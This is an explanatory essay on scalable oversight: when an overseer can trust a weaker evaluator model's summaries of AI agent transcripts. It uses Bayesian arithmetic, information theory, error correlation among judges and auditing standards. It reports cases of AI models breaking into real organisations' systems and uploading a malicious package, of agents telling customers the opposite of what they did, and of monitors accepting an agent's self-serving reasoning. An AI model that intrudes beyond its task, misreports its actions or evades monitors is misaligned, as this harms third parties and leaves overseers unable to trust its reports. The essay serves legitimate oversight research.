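# When an overseer can rely on a weaker evaluator's summary instead of the raw evidence

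## What it means to judge from a summary

Judging from a summary means deciding from someone else's shorter account of the evidence, without examining all of the evidence oneself. Auditors do this when they rely on checks by a client's own staff, and courts do it when they accept a chart in place of a roomful of account books. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now do it on a far larger scale because their AI agents produce more records than people can read. An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking many actions in a row.

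Suppose a company has run such an agent 10,000 times, on jobs like paying invoices, sorting email and editing files. Each run leaves a transcript: the user's messages, every action the agent took and every result that came back. The company wants to know which runs involved serious misconduct. A cheaper model reads each transcript and reports "clean" or "suspicious", with a short account of what happened. The company's head of safety reads the reports, opens a few transcripts and decides whether the agent may stay in service.

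Nobody at the company could read everything instead. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) used 300 agent transcripts with a median length of about 27,800 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), even with the standing instructions and the agents' hidden reasoning removed. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, a transcript of that length takes nearly an hour and a half to read, and 10,000 of them would take one person about seven working years. Some runs are much longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes a single AI research run that generated almost 13 million tokens, and notes that reviewers' time cannot grow in proportion to the volume of transcripts.

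The head of safety in this case is the *overseer*, the person or system that must make the judgment and is accountable for it. The cheaper model is the *evaluator*, which reads the evidence and reports to the overseer. The transcripts are the *raw evidence*, the full original record. A *summary* is any shorter account used in place of that record, from a single word to several pages. Its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the record, and additions, distortions and important gaps all reduce it.

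AI researchers treat this situation as part of *scalable oversight*, a term with more than one definition. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) cite two in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Amodei and colleagues (2016) meant the problem of making good use of limited human oversight when training AI. Bowman and colleagues (2022) meant the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. The first definition concerns scarcity and the second difficulty, and either problem can occur without the other. *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* argues that scarcity is more central, because people could understand almost any single action of an AI system if they spent long enough on it, but have limited time for each one. Bodkin and colleagues likewise expect the volume of AI output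 to overwhelm human oversight long before the output passes beyond expert understanding. The 10,000 transcripts are a problem of scarcity, since an expert could fully understand any one of them.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, faced this problem in 2026. According to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into the systems of real organisations. It later found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts that the scan picked out. In its later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic reported that the wider search had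 found nothing else of similar or worse severity. That conclusion depends on the scan, which excluded about 98% of the transcripts, and on the review by Claude, a model from the same family as the models under review.

### Three ways an evaluator can be weaker

An evaluator may be weaker because it has less skill, less information or less independence. It can be weaker in only one of these ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others, so each needs separate treatment.

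In AI research, a weaker evaluator is usually one that has the evidence but lacks the skill to see what it shows. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes scalable oversight as the study of techniques for less capable systems to oversee more capable ones. The cheap model in the example is less capable than the agent it reviews, and perhaps also less capable than the overseer, who would have caught things in the transcript that the model missed. Some misconduct is hard to see because no single step contains it. Nagarajan and colleagues tested rules that can be broken this way, such as a $100 limit on an agent's total payments. An evaluator can read every payment correctly and still miss the breach if it does not add them up.

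More skill doesn't help an evaluator that never receives the relevant part of the record. In *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of AI agents working under banking conduct rules, two language models from different families compared what the agents wrote to customers with what the agents had done in 3,120 episodes. The agents broke a rule in 287 of them. In 26.1% of those, about 75 episodes, both models agreed that the agent's message denied the action it had just taken; the less cautious of the two models put the share at 41.3%. Typically, a customer asks for a credit withdrawal after the permitted period and the agent processes it, but when the customer asks for an exception, the agent replies that the period has expired. A reviewer who saw only the messages would record a correct refusal.

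A summary can also lack information in less obvious places. Transect, the transcript-analysis software that Pilditch and colleagues built at the UK AI Security Institute, labels helper agents according to the instructions the main agent gave them. The developers warn that these labels may not match what the helpers actually did. In their 13-million-token example, helpers produced 89% of the tokens.

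An evaluator's report is independent to the extent that only the evidence influences it. The most obvious threat to independence is an evaluator assessing its own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had language models judge coding and tool-use actions across four datasets. The models more often failed to report a risky or faulty action when it appeared in one of their own earlier turns, as though they had just taken it, than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. Telling a model that it was the source of the action did not by itself produce the bias. This suggests that a new conversation makes the evaluation somewhat more independent even when the same model acts and evaluates, though it cannot remove blind spots the model has in both roles.

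A separate evaluator may still accept the subject's version of events. Anthropic tested whether new monitoring models, which read an agent's written reasoning after the fact, would have caught its incidents. They would have missed the one the company considered most worrying, in which the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry. In its reasoning, the agent insisted that the internet it had reached was a simulation, and the monitors accepted this. Anthropic had done something similar in its July report, which explained the intrusions largely by Claude's belief that the targets were part of the exercise. The later assessment found that the models' reasoning had been biased towards that conclusion despite considerable evidence against it, and conceded that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". The problem is harder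 when an overseer suspects that the evaluator itself might be untrustworthy. The Singapore Consensus lists the unverified alignment of the AI systems that do the overseeing as a core gap in research.

### Fabrication and omission

Any weakness in the evaluator can cause two kinds of error in a summary. A *fabrication* is a statement in the summary that the raw evidence does not support. An *omission* is raw evidence that matters to the overseer's question but is missing from the summary.

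Medicine offers clear examples of both, because many doctors now work with notes and chart summaries that AI systems write. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of such tools, lists notes that record examinations nobody performed and notes that leave out symptoms the patient had described. It lists misinterpretations separately, where the system misreads a remark that depends on its context, but many of these count as fabrications under the definition above because the record doesn't support the resulting statement. Such an error can be as small as one word. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, a study of comments from ten physicians, includes a case where an AI summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" instead of "moderate", which could have led to the wrong treatment.

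For someone who has only the summary, a fabrication is easier to catch than an omission because it is on the page. The reader may not recognise it as false, but can doubt it, ask where it came from and look up the passage that ought to support it. A cardiologist who reads the word "severe", for example, can check it against the scan. An omission gives the reader no claim to check. Suppose that one of the 10,000 agents, after paying three invoices, emailed the company's list of suppliers to an outside address, and the evaluator wrote, "The agent paid three invoices and confirmed the payments." This is true, but even a careful reading would not reveal the email, and the overseer would have no more reason to open this transcript than any other.

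Someone with access to the record can notice what a summary leaves out, as the ten physicians did. Across 147 sets of comments, they viewed the tool favourably overall, but where they found inaccuracies, they complained of missing or confusing information more often than of invented information. These counts cover only what busy doctors noticed and chose to write down, so they are weak evidence of how often each error occurs. They do suggest that checking only for false statements would have missed much of what bothered the physicians.

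Whether a gap in a summary is harmful depends on the question, so not every gap is an omission in this sense. An agent's choice of font in a spreadsheet is irrelevant to misconduct but might be central to a complaint about formatting. Researchers who need to measure omission sometimes use a broader definition. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) measures it as the share of an agent's actions that its final report never refers to, whether or not they are important.

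Some omissions are deliberate. In experiments using a set-up called consultancy, one AI model or person argues for an answer while a less able or less informed judge asks questions and then decides. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) cites 2023 work by Michael and colleagues in which human consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence, which a consultant can do without lying.

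### Verdicts, narratives, ledgers and quotations

How much an overseer can check without going back to the raw evidence depends a good deal on the form of the summary. The run with the three invoices and the stray email can serve as the example for each form.

The shortest summary is a verdict, such as "clean" or a suspicion score of 2 out of 10. It contains no evidence for the overseer to examine. The overseer can check how often this evaluator has been right before, but somebody has to read the transcript to learn whether it is right this time.

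A narrative adds reasons to the verdict. The overseer can see whether the reasons are consistent and support the verdict, and can look up a particular claim, such as the third payment. But the evaluator has already chosen what to include. If it left out the email as trivial, a coherent account of the invoices may make the overseer more confident than the word "clean" alone would have.

A *ledger* is a factual record of what the agent did, with no verdict. In the version that Nagarajan and colleagues studied, a writer model reads each transcript once, before anyone has chosen the rule to check, and is told to record only facts. A reader model later receives one rule and the ledger, but not the transcript, and gives its own verdict. The researchers tried two layouts. The structured ledger has seven fixed sections, including a chronological list of the actions that changed something and a count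 of operations. The narrative ledger is about 1,100 tokens of continuous prose that covers every action with its recipients, amounts and outcomes. Either layout should record the stray email and its address alongside the other actions. An overseer who thinks of a new question months later, such as whether any agent wrote to an address the user never mentioned, can then check all 10,000 ledgers for the answer. The count of operations also helps slightly in detecting omissions, since a list of eleven actions with a stated total of twelve suggests that one is missing. But the same writer supplies both the list and the count, and, as with any other summary, the overseer can't recover a fact that the writer left out.

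The last form quotes the record or links to it. In Transect, for example, a reviewer can follow each label on a run's timeline back to the transcript turns it describes. Fabrication is then easy to catch, because the overseer can compare a statement with its source in seconds. Omission is much harder to catch, since the evaluator also chooses which passages to quote. A report on the invoices could quote all three payment confirmations word for word and still leave out something important. Pilditch and colleagues are also cautious about Transect, their own tool. It can show that several models agree on a label, but the label may still be wrong, and they warn that careless use of AI in transcript analysis could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims".

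### The running example in numbers

The company's evaluator returns a verdict with a short narrative. Suppose the overseer has 10,000 of these, and 1% of the transcripts contain serious misconduct. The evaluator's *sensitivity*, the share of bad cases that it reports as bad, is 80%. Its *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless cases that it reports as bad, is 2%. These figures are assumptions, chosen to give round numbers. Real misconduct can be much rarer, as in Anthropic's first review, where the six runs came to about one in 23,500.

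With these figures, 100 transcripts are bad and 9,900 are harmless. The evaluator flags 80 of the bad ones and misses 20. It also flags 198 of the harmless ones.

| | Reported "suspicious" | Reported "clean" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious misconduct | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

The overseer sees only the bottom row, which shows 278 reports of "suspicious" and 9,722 of "clean". Twenty of the runs reported as clean are bad, but the overseer can't tell which from the reports. When is the overseer justified in relying on such reports, given what is known about the evaluator's skill, information and independence? And how many of the underlying transcripts must someone still read?

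## How much a weaker evaluator's report can tell

A report is useful if it changes the overseer's estimate of the probability of misconduct enough to affect a decision. Suppose for now that the evaluator makes mistakes but doesn't try to please or mislead anyone. The value of its report then depends on its error rates and on how common misconduct is.

### What a flag or a "clean" report is worth

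In the running example, 80 of the 278 flagged transcripts are bad, so a flag raises the probability of serious misconduct from 1% to about 29%. Only 20 of the 9,722 transcripts reported as clean are bad, so a "clean" report lowers the probability to about 0.2%. Bayes' rule gives the same answers without the table. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

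The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report on a bad run divided by its probability on a harmless run. For a flag it is 80% / 2%, or 40, which turns odds of 1 to 99 that the run is bad into 40 to 99. For a "clean" report it is 20% / 98%, or about 0.2, which turns the same starting odds into roughly 1 to 485.

Seven in ten flags are false, even though the evaluator flags only 2% of harmless runs, because there are 99 harmless runs for every bad one. When misconduct is rarer, a flag is less likely to be correct. At the rate in Anthropic's first review, about one run in 23,500, only about one in 590 of this evaluator's flags would be correct.

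An assumed sensitivity of 80% may also be too high. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that automatically checked the quality of a deployed ordering agent for food and drink brands in South-East Asia. The judge caught well under a quarter of the systematic problems that people confirmed when they reviewed all the test transcripts. It may have missed some of these because its scoring guide covered only intent, brand voice and personalisation. With a sensitivity of 20% and the same false-alarm rate, a "clean" report would lower the probability of misconduct only from 1% to 0.82%.

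### How the evaluator's errors limit any report

The evaluator's two error rates limit how much its verdict can change the probability of misconduct. With a false-alarm rate of 2%, even an evaluator that never missed a bad run would have a likelihood ratio of only 50, so a flag would raise the probability of misconduct from 1% to 34%. If the evaluator catches 80% of bad runs, its false-alarm rate must be below about 0.8% for most of its flags to be right. Because it misses one bad run in five, a "clean" report can cut the odds of misconduct by at most a factor of five.

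A similar ceiling applies to reports of particular facts. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, worked out the value of court testimony by splitting the reasoning into stages. If a witness testifies that the defendant was at the scene, the court must first judge whether the defendant was there, given the witness's reliability, and then how strongly being there points to guilt. This staged reasoning is called *cascaded inference*.

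Suppose the evaluator reports that an agent emailed an outside address. Let *a* be the share of bad runs that contain such an email and *b* the share of harmless runs that do. Let *h* be the evaluator's hit rate, the probability that it reports such an email when there is one, and *f* the probability that it reports one when there is none. On a bad run, the evaluator can report an email correctly, with probability *ah*, or by mistake, with probability (1 − *a*)*f*. Adding these, and doing the same for harmless runs, gives:

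likelihood ratio of the report = [*a*(*h* − *f*) + *f*] / [*b*(*h* − *f*) + *f*]

If *h* is greater than *f*, this ratio is largest when every bad run contains such an email and no harmless run does, in which case it equals *h*/*f*. So however incriminating the fact is, a report of it cannot multiply the odds by more than the evaluator's hit rate divided by its false-report rate.

Below that ceiling, the strength of a report also depends on how rare the reported fact is. Suppose that 50% of bad runs and 1% of harmless runs contain an outside email. Seeing the email directly would multiply the odds of misconduct by 50. If *h* is 80% and *f* is 2%, the evaluator's report would multiply them by only about 15. Now suppose that the email is ten times rarer in both groups, at 5% and 0.1%. Seeing it would still multiply the odds by 50, but the report would multiply them by less than 3, because most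 such reports would now be mistakes. Schum and Martin advise that the rarer the reported event, the more credible its source needs to be.

The formula assumes that the evaluator's hit rate is the same in bad runs as in harmless ones. An agent that hides a suspicious email among dozens of routine ones would lower the hit rate only in bad runs. Schum and Martin's fuller version has a separate rate for each case, and they found that small differences between the two rates greatly change the value of testimony.

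### Why a better reader can't restore what the summary lost

The statistician David Blackwell gave a general account of when one source of evidence is better than another. He treated any observation whose results depend on the truth as an *experiment*, so a transcript and a report on it are both experiments. Later writers call one experiment a *garbling* of another if someone who doesn't know the truth could produce the first experiment's results from the second's, possibly by adding randomness. The evaluator's report is a garbling of the transcript because the evaluator works only from the transcript.

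Blackwell (1951) proved in *Comparison of Experiments* that a garbling is never more useful than the original, whatever the decision and however bad each mistake would be. An overseer who has the transcript could always run the evaluator on it and act on the result, so the transcript is at least as useful as the report. The converse is harder to prove. If one experiment is at least as good as another for every decision, then the other must be a garbling of it. Blackwell proved this for questions with two possible answers, such as whether there was misconduct. Others extended the result, and Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, removed a remaining restriction.

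Many pairs of evaluators cannot be ranked by this standard. A model that flags more runs, with a sensitivity of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, would miss 5 bad runs where the company's evaluator misses 20, but it would raise 990 false alarms instead of 198. Nobody could reproduce either model's performance by randomly adding flags to the other's reports or removing them, so neither is a garbling of the other. The better choice depends on how much harm a missed bad run does compared with a false alarm.

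Information theory has a similar result, the *data-processing inequality*. In words, processing evidence cannot add information about the question. In symbols, let *Y* be the truth, *X* the transcript and *T* a summary made from *X* alone. Then:

*I*(*Y*; *T*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *X*)

Here *I* is *mutual information*, the average amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. By this measure, the verdicts in the running example remove about 45% of the overseer's uncertainty about which runs are bad. The words "from *X* alone" matter because an evaluator that looked up the outside address in the company's supplier database could add information that the transcript lacks.

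Skill doesn't help an evaluator when the evidence contains nothing relevant. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested AI monitors on agent transcripts designed so that a single transcript gave no clue about which of two classes it belonged to. The monitors scored between 49.6% and 50.3%, no better than guessing, whether the transcripts had 2 turns or 64.

### Enough for one question, useless for another

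A summary can be a *sufficient statistic* for a question, which means that once someone has the summary, the rest of the record gives no further help in answering the question. The two sides of the data-processing inequality are then equal.

Suppose an agent with a total spending limit of $100 makes payments of $40, $35 and $30. The total, $105, is sufficient for deciding whether the agent broke the limit, and an overseer with all three receipts could do no better. But the total doesn't help the overseer decide whether the agent paid the right suppliers or emailed their details to an outsider.

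A sufficient summary can be very short. Blackwell showed that, for any decision that depends on which of a fixed set of possibilities is true, an experiment's result can be replaced by the probability of each possibility given that result. So if the only issue is whether misconduct occurred, a perfect evaluator could replace a 27,800-token transcript with one number, the probability of misconduct given everything in it. That number would not help an overseer who later wanted to know who received the email.

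People need to be able to use a ledger to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. A summary is sufficient for every possible question only if someone could rebuild the whole record from it. A shorter ledger omits something, so its writer needs at least a rough idea of what later readers will ask.

### When a shorter record helps a limited reader

Both theorems compare the best possible uses of the evidence, so they assume a reader who can find everything relevant in the transcript and draw every correct conclusion from it. That assumption doesn't hold for a head of safety who has five minutes for a transcript that takes an hour and a half to read, or for a model that performs poorly on long documents.

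Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, redefined information to allow for such limits. Let *V* be the set of prediction methods a particular reader can use. The usable information in *X* about *Y* is how much access to *X* improves the best predictions of *Y* that the reader can make with methods in *V*. If *V* includes every possible method, this is ordinary mutual information and the data-processing inequality holds, but the inequality can fail when *V* is smaller.

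Their example is an encrypted message. With unlimited computing power, anyone could recover the plain text, so by the ordinary definition the encrypted and plain versions contain the same information. But someone who can read and can't break the code learns almost nothing from the encrypted version and a great deal from the plain one, so decryption creates usable information for that reader. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, likewise argue that what an observer can learn from data depends on its computing resources, and that the same data can look random to one observer and structured to another.

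A long transcript is far easier to use than an encrypted message, but length alone can still reduce a model's performance. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five language models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Even when the models could retrieve all the relevant information, their performance fell by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew longer. Performance improved when a model recited the relevant evidence before solving the problem, in effect writing itself a short summary.

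Those models are now more than a year old, and newer ones differ widely. *The Oversight Gap* gave seven monitors a pair of transcripts and a rule, so they had the information they needed. Two of them were near-perfect on short sessions but barely better than chance on long ones. Nothing in their results on short sessions predicted this, so an overseer can't assume that error rates measured on short transcripts will hold for long ones.

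A summary can help a limited reader if the gain from easier reading outweighs the loss from what it omits. In the ledger experiment by Nagarajan and colleagues, for instance, the shorter record worked better. The summariser need not be more capable than the overseer, because a weaker model that reads every line may notice an email that an expert skimming for five minutes would miss.

### Summaries of summaries

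Large companies may have a second model condense the evaluator's reports for the overseer. If the evaluator keeps 80% of the facts that matter and the second model keeps 80% of those it receives, 64% reach the overseer. A third summariser with the same rate would leave 51%. The loss is smaller if the summarisers tend to omit the same facts, since a later one can't lose what an earlier one has already dropped.

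Errors accumulate in chains of verdicts too. Suppose the second model passes on 80% of the evaluator's flags and mistakenly turns 2% of its "clean" reports into flags. The chain's sensitivity is then 64.4% and its false-alarm rate 3.6%. When a flag reaches the overseer, the probability of misconduct is 15%, about half what it would be if the flag came straight from the evaluator.

Schum and Martin found that a chain of reports can be no stronger than its weakest link. If each stage depends only on the one before it, it doesn't matter where the weak link is. A highly capable model that summarises a poor evaluator's notes still has only those notes to work with. Unlike direct testimony, second-hand testimony can also misreport what the original source said. For example, a second summariser can add a claim that the evaluator never made.

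### Why two agreeing reports may be worth little more than one

The overseer can have two evaluators read the same transcripts separately instead of placing the second after the first. If their mistakes are independent, two flags, each with a likelihood ratio of 40, multiply the odds of misconduct by 1,600 and raise its probability to 94%. If both evaluators always make the same mistakes, the second adds no information.

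Most pairs fall somewhere between these extremes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that applies directly. If two evaluators miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of the bad cases, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√[*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)]

If two evaluators' errors are uncorrelated, the share of bad cases that both miss is the product of their miss rates. Whatever the correlation, that share can't exceed the smaller of the two rates. For example, if one evaluator misses 10% of bad cases and the other misses 5%, both would miss 0.5% if their errors were independent, but they could both miss as many as 5%.

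For the running example, suppose the second evaluator has the same error rates as the first. The table uses a correlation of 0.39 for both misses and false alarms. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports this average correlation among the errors of nine language models.

| | One evaluator | Two, independent errors | Two, correlation 0.39 | Two, identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
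| Probability of misconduct if all flag the run | 29% | 94% | 47% | 29% |
| Probability of misconduct if all report "clean" | 0.21% | 0.04% | 0.11% | 0.21% |
| Bad runs that all of them miss, out of 100 | 20 | 4 | 10 | 20 |

An overseer who wrongly assumed independence would treat two flags as near proof, when the true probability of misconduct was slightly below one half.

Kohli's nine models came from seven model families. They judged how short texts relate to each other, for example whether one statement contradicts another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item. The study measures a panel's *effective number* of independent votes, which for *k* judges with average correlation *ρ* is:

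*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent ones, and adding more similar judges could not raise that number above about 2.6. On the main dataset, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges would have been right on almost every such item. People disagree about many of these items, so some of the "errors" are minority opinions. Reading agent transcripts is also a different task, so the exact correlation may not carry over, but Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already shown in general that a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones.

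Choosing models from different developers gives only limited protection against shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 models from five families, using simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to tell whether they treated a claim as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share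 rose slightly. These results favour choosing the more accurate second evaluator over one chosen only because it comes from a different family.

The overseer can't measure shared errors by watching how often the evaluators disagree. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) shows mathematically that an error common to all judges survives averaging and doesn't affect their disagreement, so finding it requires outside evidence or further assumptions. Consistency tests can reveal some shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues gave two models pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. If both models accept both claims, they share an error, which can be detected without knowing the right answer. After correction for a general tendency to answer yes, this test exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors in the models' written answers. In the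 rest, both models consistently accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

An overseer must therefore still check some answers against the truth, even with a weak evaluator's help. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when an AI judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no statistical correction of the judge's scores can cut the number of verified answers needed by more than half.

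People also tend to overrate agreement between witnesses. In Schum and Martin's experiments, 20 people weighed evidence that included four cases where two witnesses of similar credibility said the same thing. When they judged each item of testimony as a whole, they gave the second witness about as much weight as the first. They then estimated separate factors, such as how likely each witness was to be mistaken, and the researchers combined these estimates by formula. This gave the second witness only about 17% to 66% of the first witness's weight. The formula also includes the possibility that one witness influenced the other. An overseer can reduce that risk by not showing the second evaluator the first one's report.

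Correlation between evaluators' errors matters less when the evaluators disagree. *A Problem in Cascaded Inference* (Schum and Kelly, 1973) studied how to weigh conflicting reports from unreliable sources. In the running example, the probability of misconduct after one flag and one "clean" report is 7.6%, whether the errors are independent or have a correlation of 0.39. The probability is the same because correlation makes disagreement rarer by the same proportion in bad and harmless runs.

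### When to read the raw evidence

The overseer should read a transcript when the expected loss that reading would avoid exceeds the cost of reading it. Suppose that a reader costs $100 an hour, so that an hour and a half costs $150. Undetected misconduct costs the company $20,000 on average, and a careful reader always recognises misconduct in time to prevent that loss. If the company would otherwise let a run stand, reading is worthwhile when:

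probability of misconduct × $20,000 > $150

The threshold is a 0.75% probability of misconduct. Without an evaluator, every run has a 1% probability of misconduct and an expected loss of $200, so the company should read all 10,000 transcripts at a cost of $1.5 million.

A "clean" report lowers the expected loss on a run to about $41, which is too little to justify spending $150 to read the transcript. A flagged run has an expected loss of about $5,760 if the company lets it stand. Reversing the agent's work without reading the transcript would waste $2,000 if the run was harmless, so the expected waste on a flagged run is about $1,420. Reading the transcript avoids both losses and is easily worth $150. The company therefore reads the 278 flagged transcripts for $41,700 and accepts an expected loss of $400,000 from the 20 bad runs the evaluator misses. The total is about $442,000, so the reports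 save more than $1 million, minus the cost of running the evaluator.

If the evaluator's sensitivity were only 20%, it would be useless here. A "clean" report would leave an expected loss of about $164 per run, so the company would still have to read every transcript. If undetected misconduct cost more than about $73,000 on average, the company would also have to read every transcript, even those the original evaluator reported as "clean".

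## How auditors decide whether to rely on other people's work

The company in the running example could work out which transcripts to read because it knew its evaluator's error rates. Many overseers don't know these rates. External auditors also have to decide whether to rely on other people's work. Under their professional standards, they base this decision on what they can learn about the people who did the work and on checks of part of it.

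An *external auditor* is an accountant from an outside firm who examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they contain a *material misstatement*, an error or fraud large enough to matter to the people who use them. Many companies also have *internal auditors*, usually employees, who examine the company's records and its *controls*, such as a rule that two managers must approve any large payment. If the internal auditors have already watched warehouse staff count the stock, or traced a batch of sales through the accounting system, the external auditor may use that work instead of repeating all of it. A *specialist* is an expert in a field other than accounting or auditing, such as an actuary who calculates how much a company owes its future pensioners.

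Auditing standards have separate rules for relying on internal auditors and on specialists. Internal auditors know the company well but work for it, so the main doubt about them is their independence. The difficulty with specialists is that the external auditor has to judge work he or she could not have done.

### Three conditions for using internal auditors' work

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing standards for use around the world. Its *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* sets three conditions that the external auditor must evaluate before using an internal audit team's work.

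The first condition is objectivity, the ability to do the work without letting bias, conflicts of interest or other people's influence override professional judgment. An outsider can't observe this directly, so the auditor looks at the team's position in the company. The auditor asks whether the team reports to the board of directors or to the managers whose work it checks, and who decides its pay. The auditor also asks whether the team runs any of the operations it audits, and whether management can stop it from passing findings to the external auditor. Reporting to management counts as a significant threat to objectivity unless other safeguards reduce the threat enough.

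Second, the auditor assesses the team's competence by considering its training and experience, its knowledge of the company's industry and accounting rules, and whether it has enough people for a company of that size.

The third condition is a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control. The team should follow written procedures for assessing risks, planning and documenting its work, and reporting the results. This approach distinguishes an internal audit team from other employees who perform similar checks. The external auditor treats those employees' checks as part of the company's own controls, and has to test whether they work before giving them any weight.

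If a team fails any one of the conditions, the external auditor may not use its work. Above the minimum, objectivity and competence are matters of degree, and more of either allows more reliance, but neither can make up for a serious lack of the other. Suppose a highly skilled team detects 95% of serious errors, but its manager lets it report only one in ten of those it finds. The external auditor then hears of 9.5% of the errors. A completely honest team that detects only 10% of them is about as useful, and a clean report from either team is very weak evidence that there are no serious errors.

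### Less reliance where judgment and risk are greater

Even when a team meets all three conditions, the external auditor can't leave all the work to it. Under ISA 610, the external auditor must use less of the team's work, and do more directly, when the work involves more judgment, the risk of a material misstatement is higher, the team's objectivity has weaker support, or the team is less competent.

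An external auditor can use internal auditors' work on tasks such as stock counts, tests of controls and checks on compliance with regulations. The external auditor must personally make the significant judgments in the audit, such as how high the risks are, whether there has been enough testing and whether the company's major estimates are reasonable. For the risks that matter most, the external auditor can use internal auditors' work only for procedures that need limited judgment. When a risk is not low, internal auditors' work alone is unlikely to be enough.

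One of the standard's examples shows how finely the external auditor may have to divide a task. Suppose there is a high risk that a company has overvalued the money its customers owe it. An internal auditor working for the external auditor could check the list that shows how long each bill has been overdue. That internal auditor should not decide whether the company has set aside enough to cover the bills that customers will never pay. Both jobs use the same list, but the second requires forecasting who will pay.

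After planning each area separately, the external auditor must consider how much the audit as a whole relies on internal auditors. Many small decisions to rely on them could each be reasonable but together leave the external auditor too little involved in the audit. The external auditor remains solely responsible for the audit, even when using someone else's work.

### Reperformance

An external auditor who plans to use internal auditors' work must read their reports on it, then examine the body of work as a whole. The external auditor must determine whether the team planned, supervised and documented the work properly, had enough evidence for its conclusions, and wrote reports that match its results. The last check shows whether the summary is faithful to the work, because a team may do careful tests and then describe the results too favourably.

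Interviews, observation and a review of the team's working papers can help to answer these questions, but the auditor must also do some *reperformance*, which means independently repeating part of the work and comparing the conclusions. The IAASB considers this more persuasive than the other methods. One reason is that it can reveal omissions. An invoice that the internal auditor overlooked won't appear in the working papers, but someone who starts again from the invoices can find it.

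The auditor may reperform the internal auditors' work on the same items or, where that isn't possible, on enough similar ones. If the two reach different conclusions about the same invoice, at least one of them is wrong, whereas results from similar items might differ because of which items were chosen. Auditors don't need to reperform work in every area, and are more likely to do so where the internal auditors used more judgment or the risk is higher. The standard sets no minimum number of items, which is a question for audit sampling.

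The auditor's findings may also change the original decision to rely on the team. ISA 610 requires the auditor to evaluate whether the earlier conclusions about objectivity, competence and discipline still hold, and whether the planned amount of reliance is still appropriate. The same step would matter in the running example if the head of safety reread 20 transcripts that the evaluator had reported as clean and found serious misconduct in one. If the evaluator caught 80% of bad runs, a sample of 20 would contain a missed bad run only about 4% of the time. Correcting that one report would not be enough, because the discovery would cast doubt on the 9,702 "clean" reports that nobody has reread.

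### When internal auditors work under the external auditor's direction

External auditors can also give tasks directly to a client's internal auditors, an arrangement called *direct assistance*. Some countries prohibit or restrict it. Where the law allows it, the external auditor must ask the internal auditors about any interests and relationships that could affect their objectivity. The client must agree in writing to let its internal auditors follow the external auditor's instructions and not to interfere.

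The IAASB expects external auditors to supervise internal auditors more extensively than they supervise their own staff, because internal auditors are not independent of the company. When reviewing the internal auditors' work, the external auditor must still check some of it against the underlying evidence.

Internal auditors are not allowed to do some tasks even under supervision. They may not help with significant judgments, or with higher-risk work that needs more than limited judgment. They also may not work on matters they have already covered in their own reports, since they would be reviewing their own work, or help decide how far to rely on internal audit. They should not help choose the external auditor's unannounced tests, because someone at the company would then know about the tests in advance.

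### The American rules

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets standards for audits of public companies and inspects the firms that perform them. Under AS 2605, its standard on internal auditors, which is older than ISA 610, the external auditor assesses the internal auditors' competence and objectivity. Discipline isn't a separate condition as it is in ISA 610, but the quality of the internal audit team's procedures, supervision and documentation counts towards its competence.

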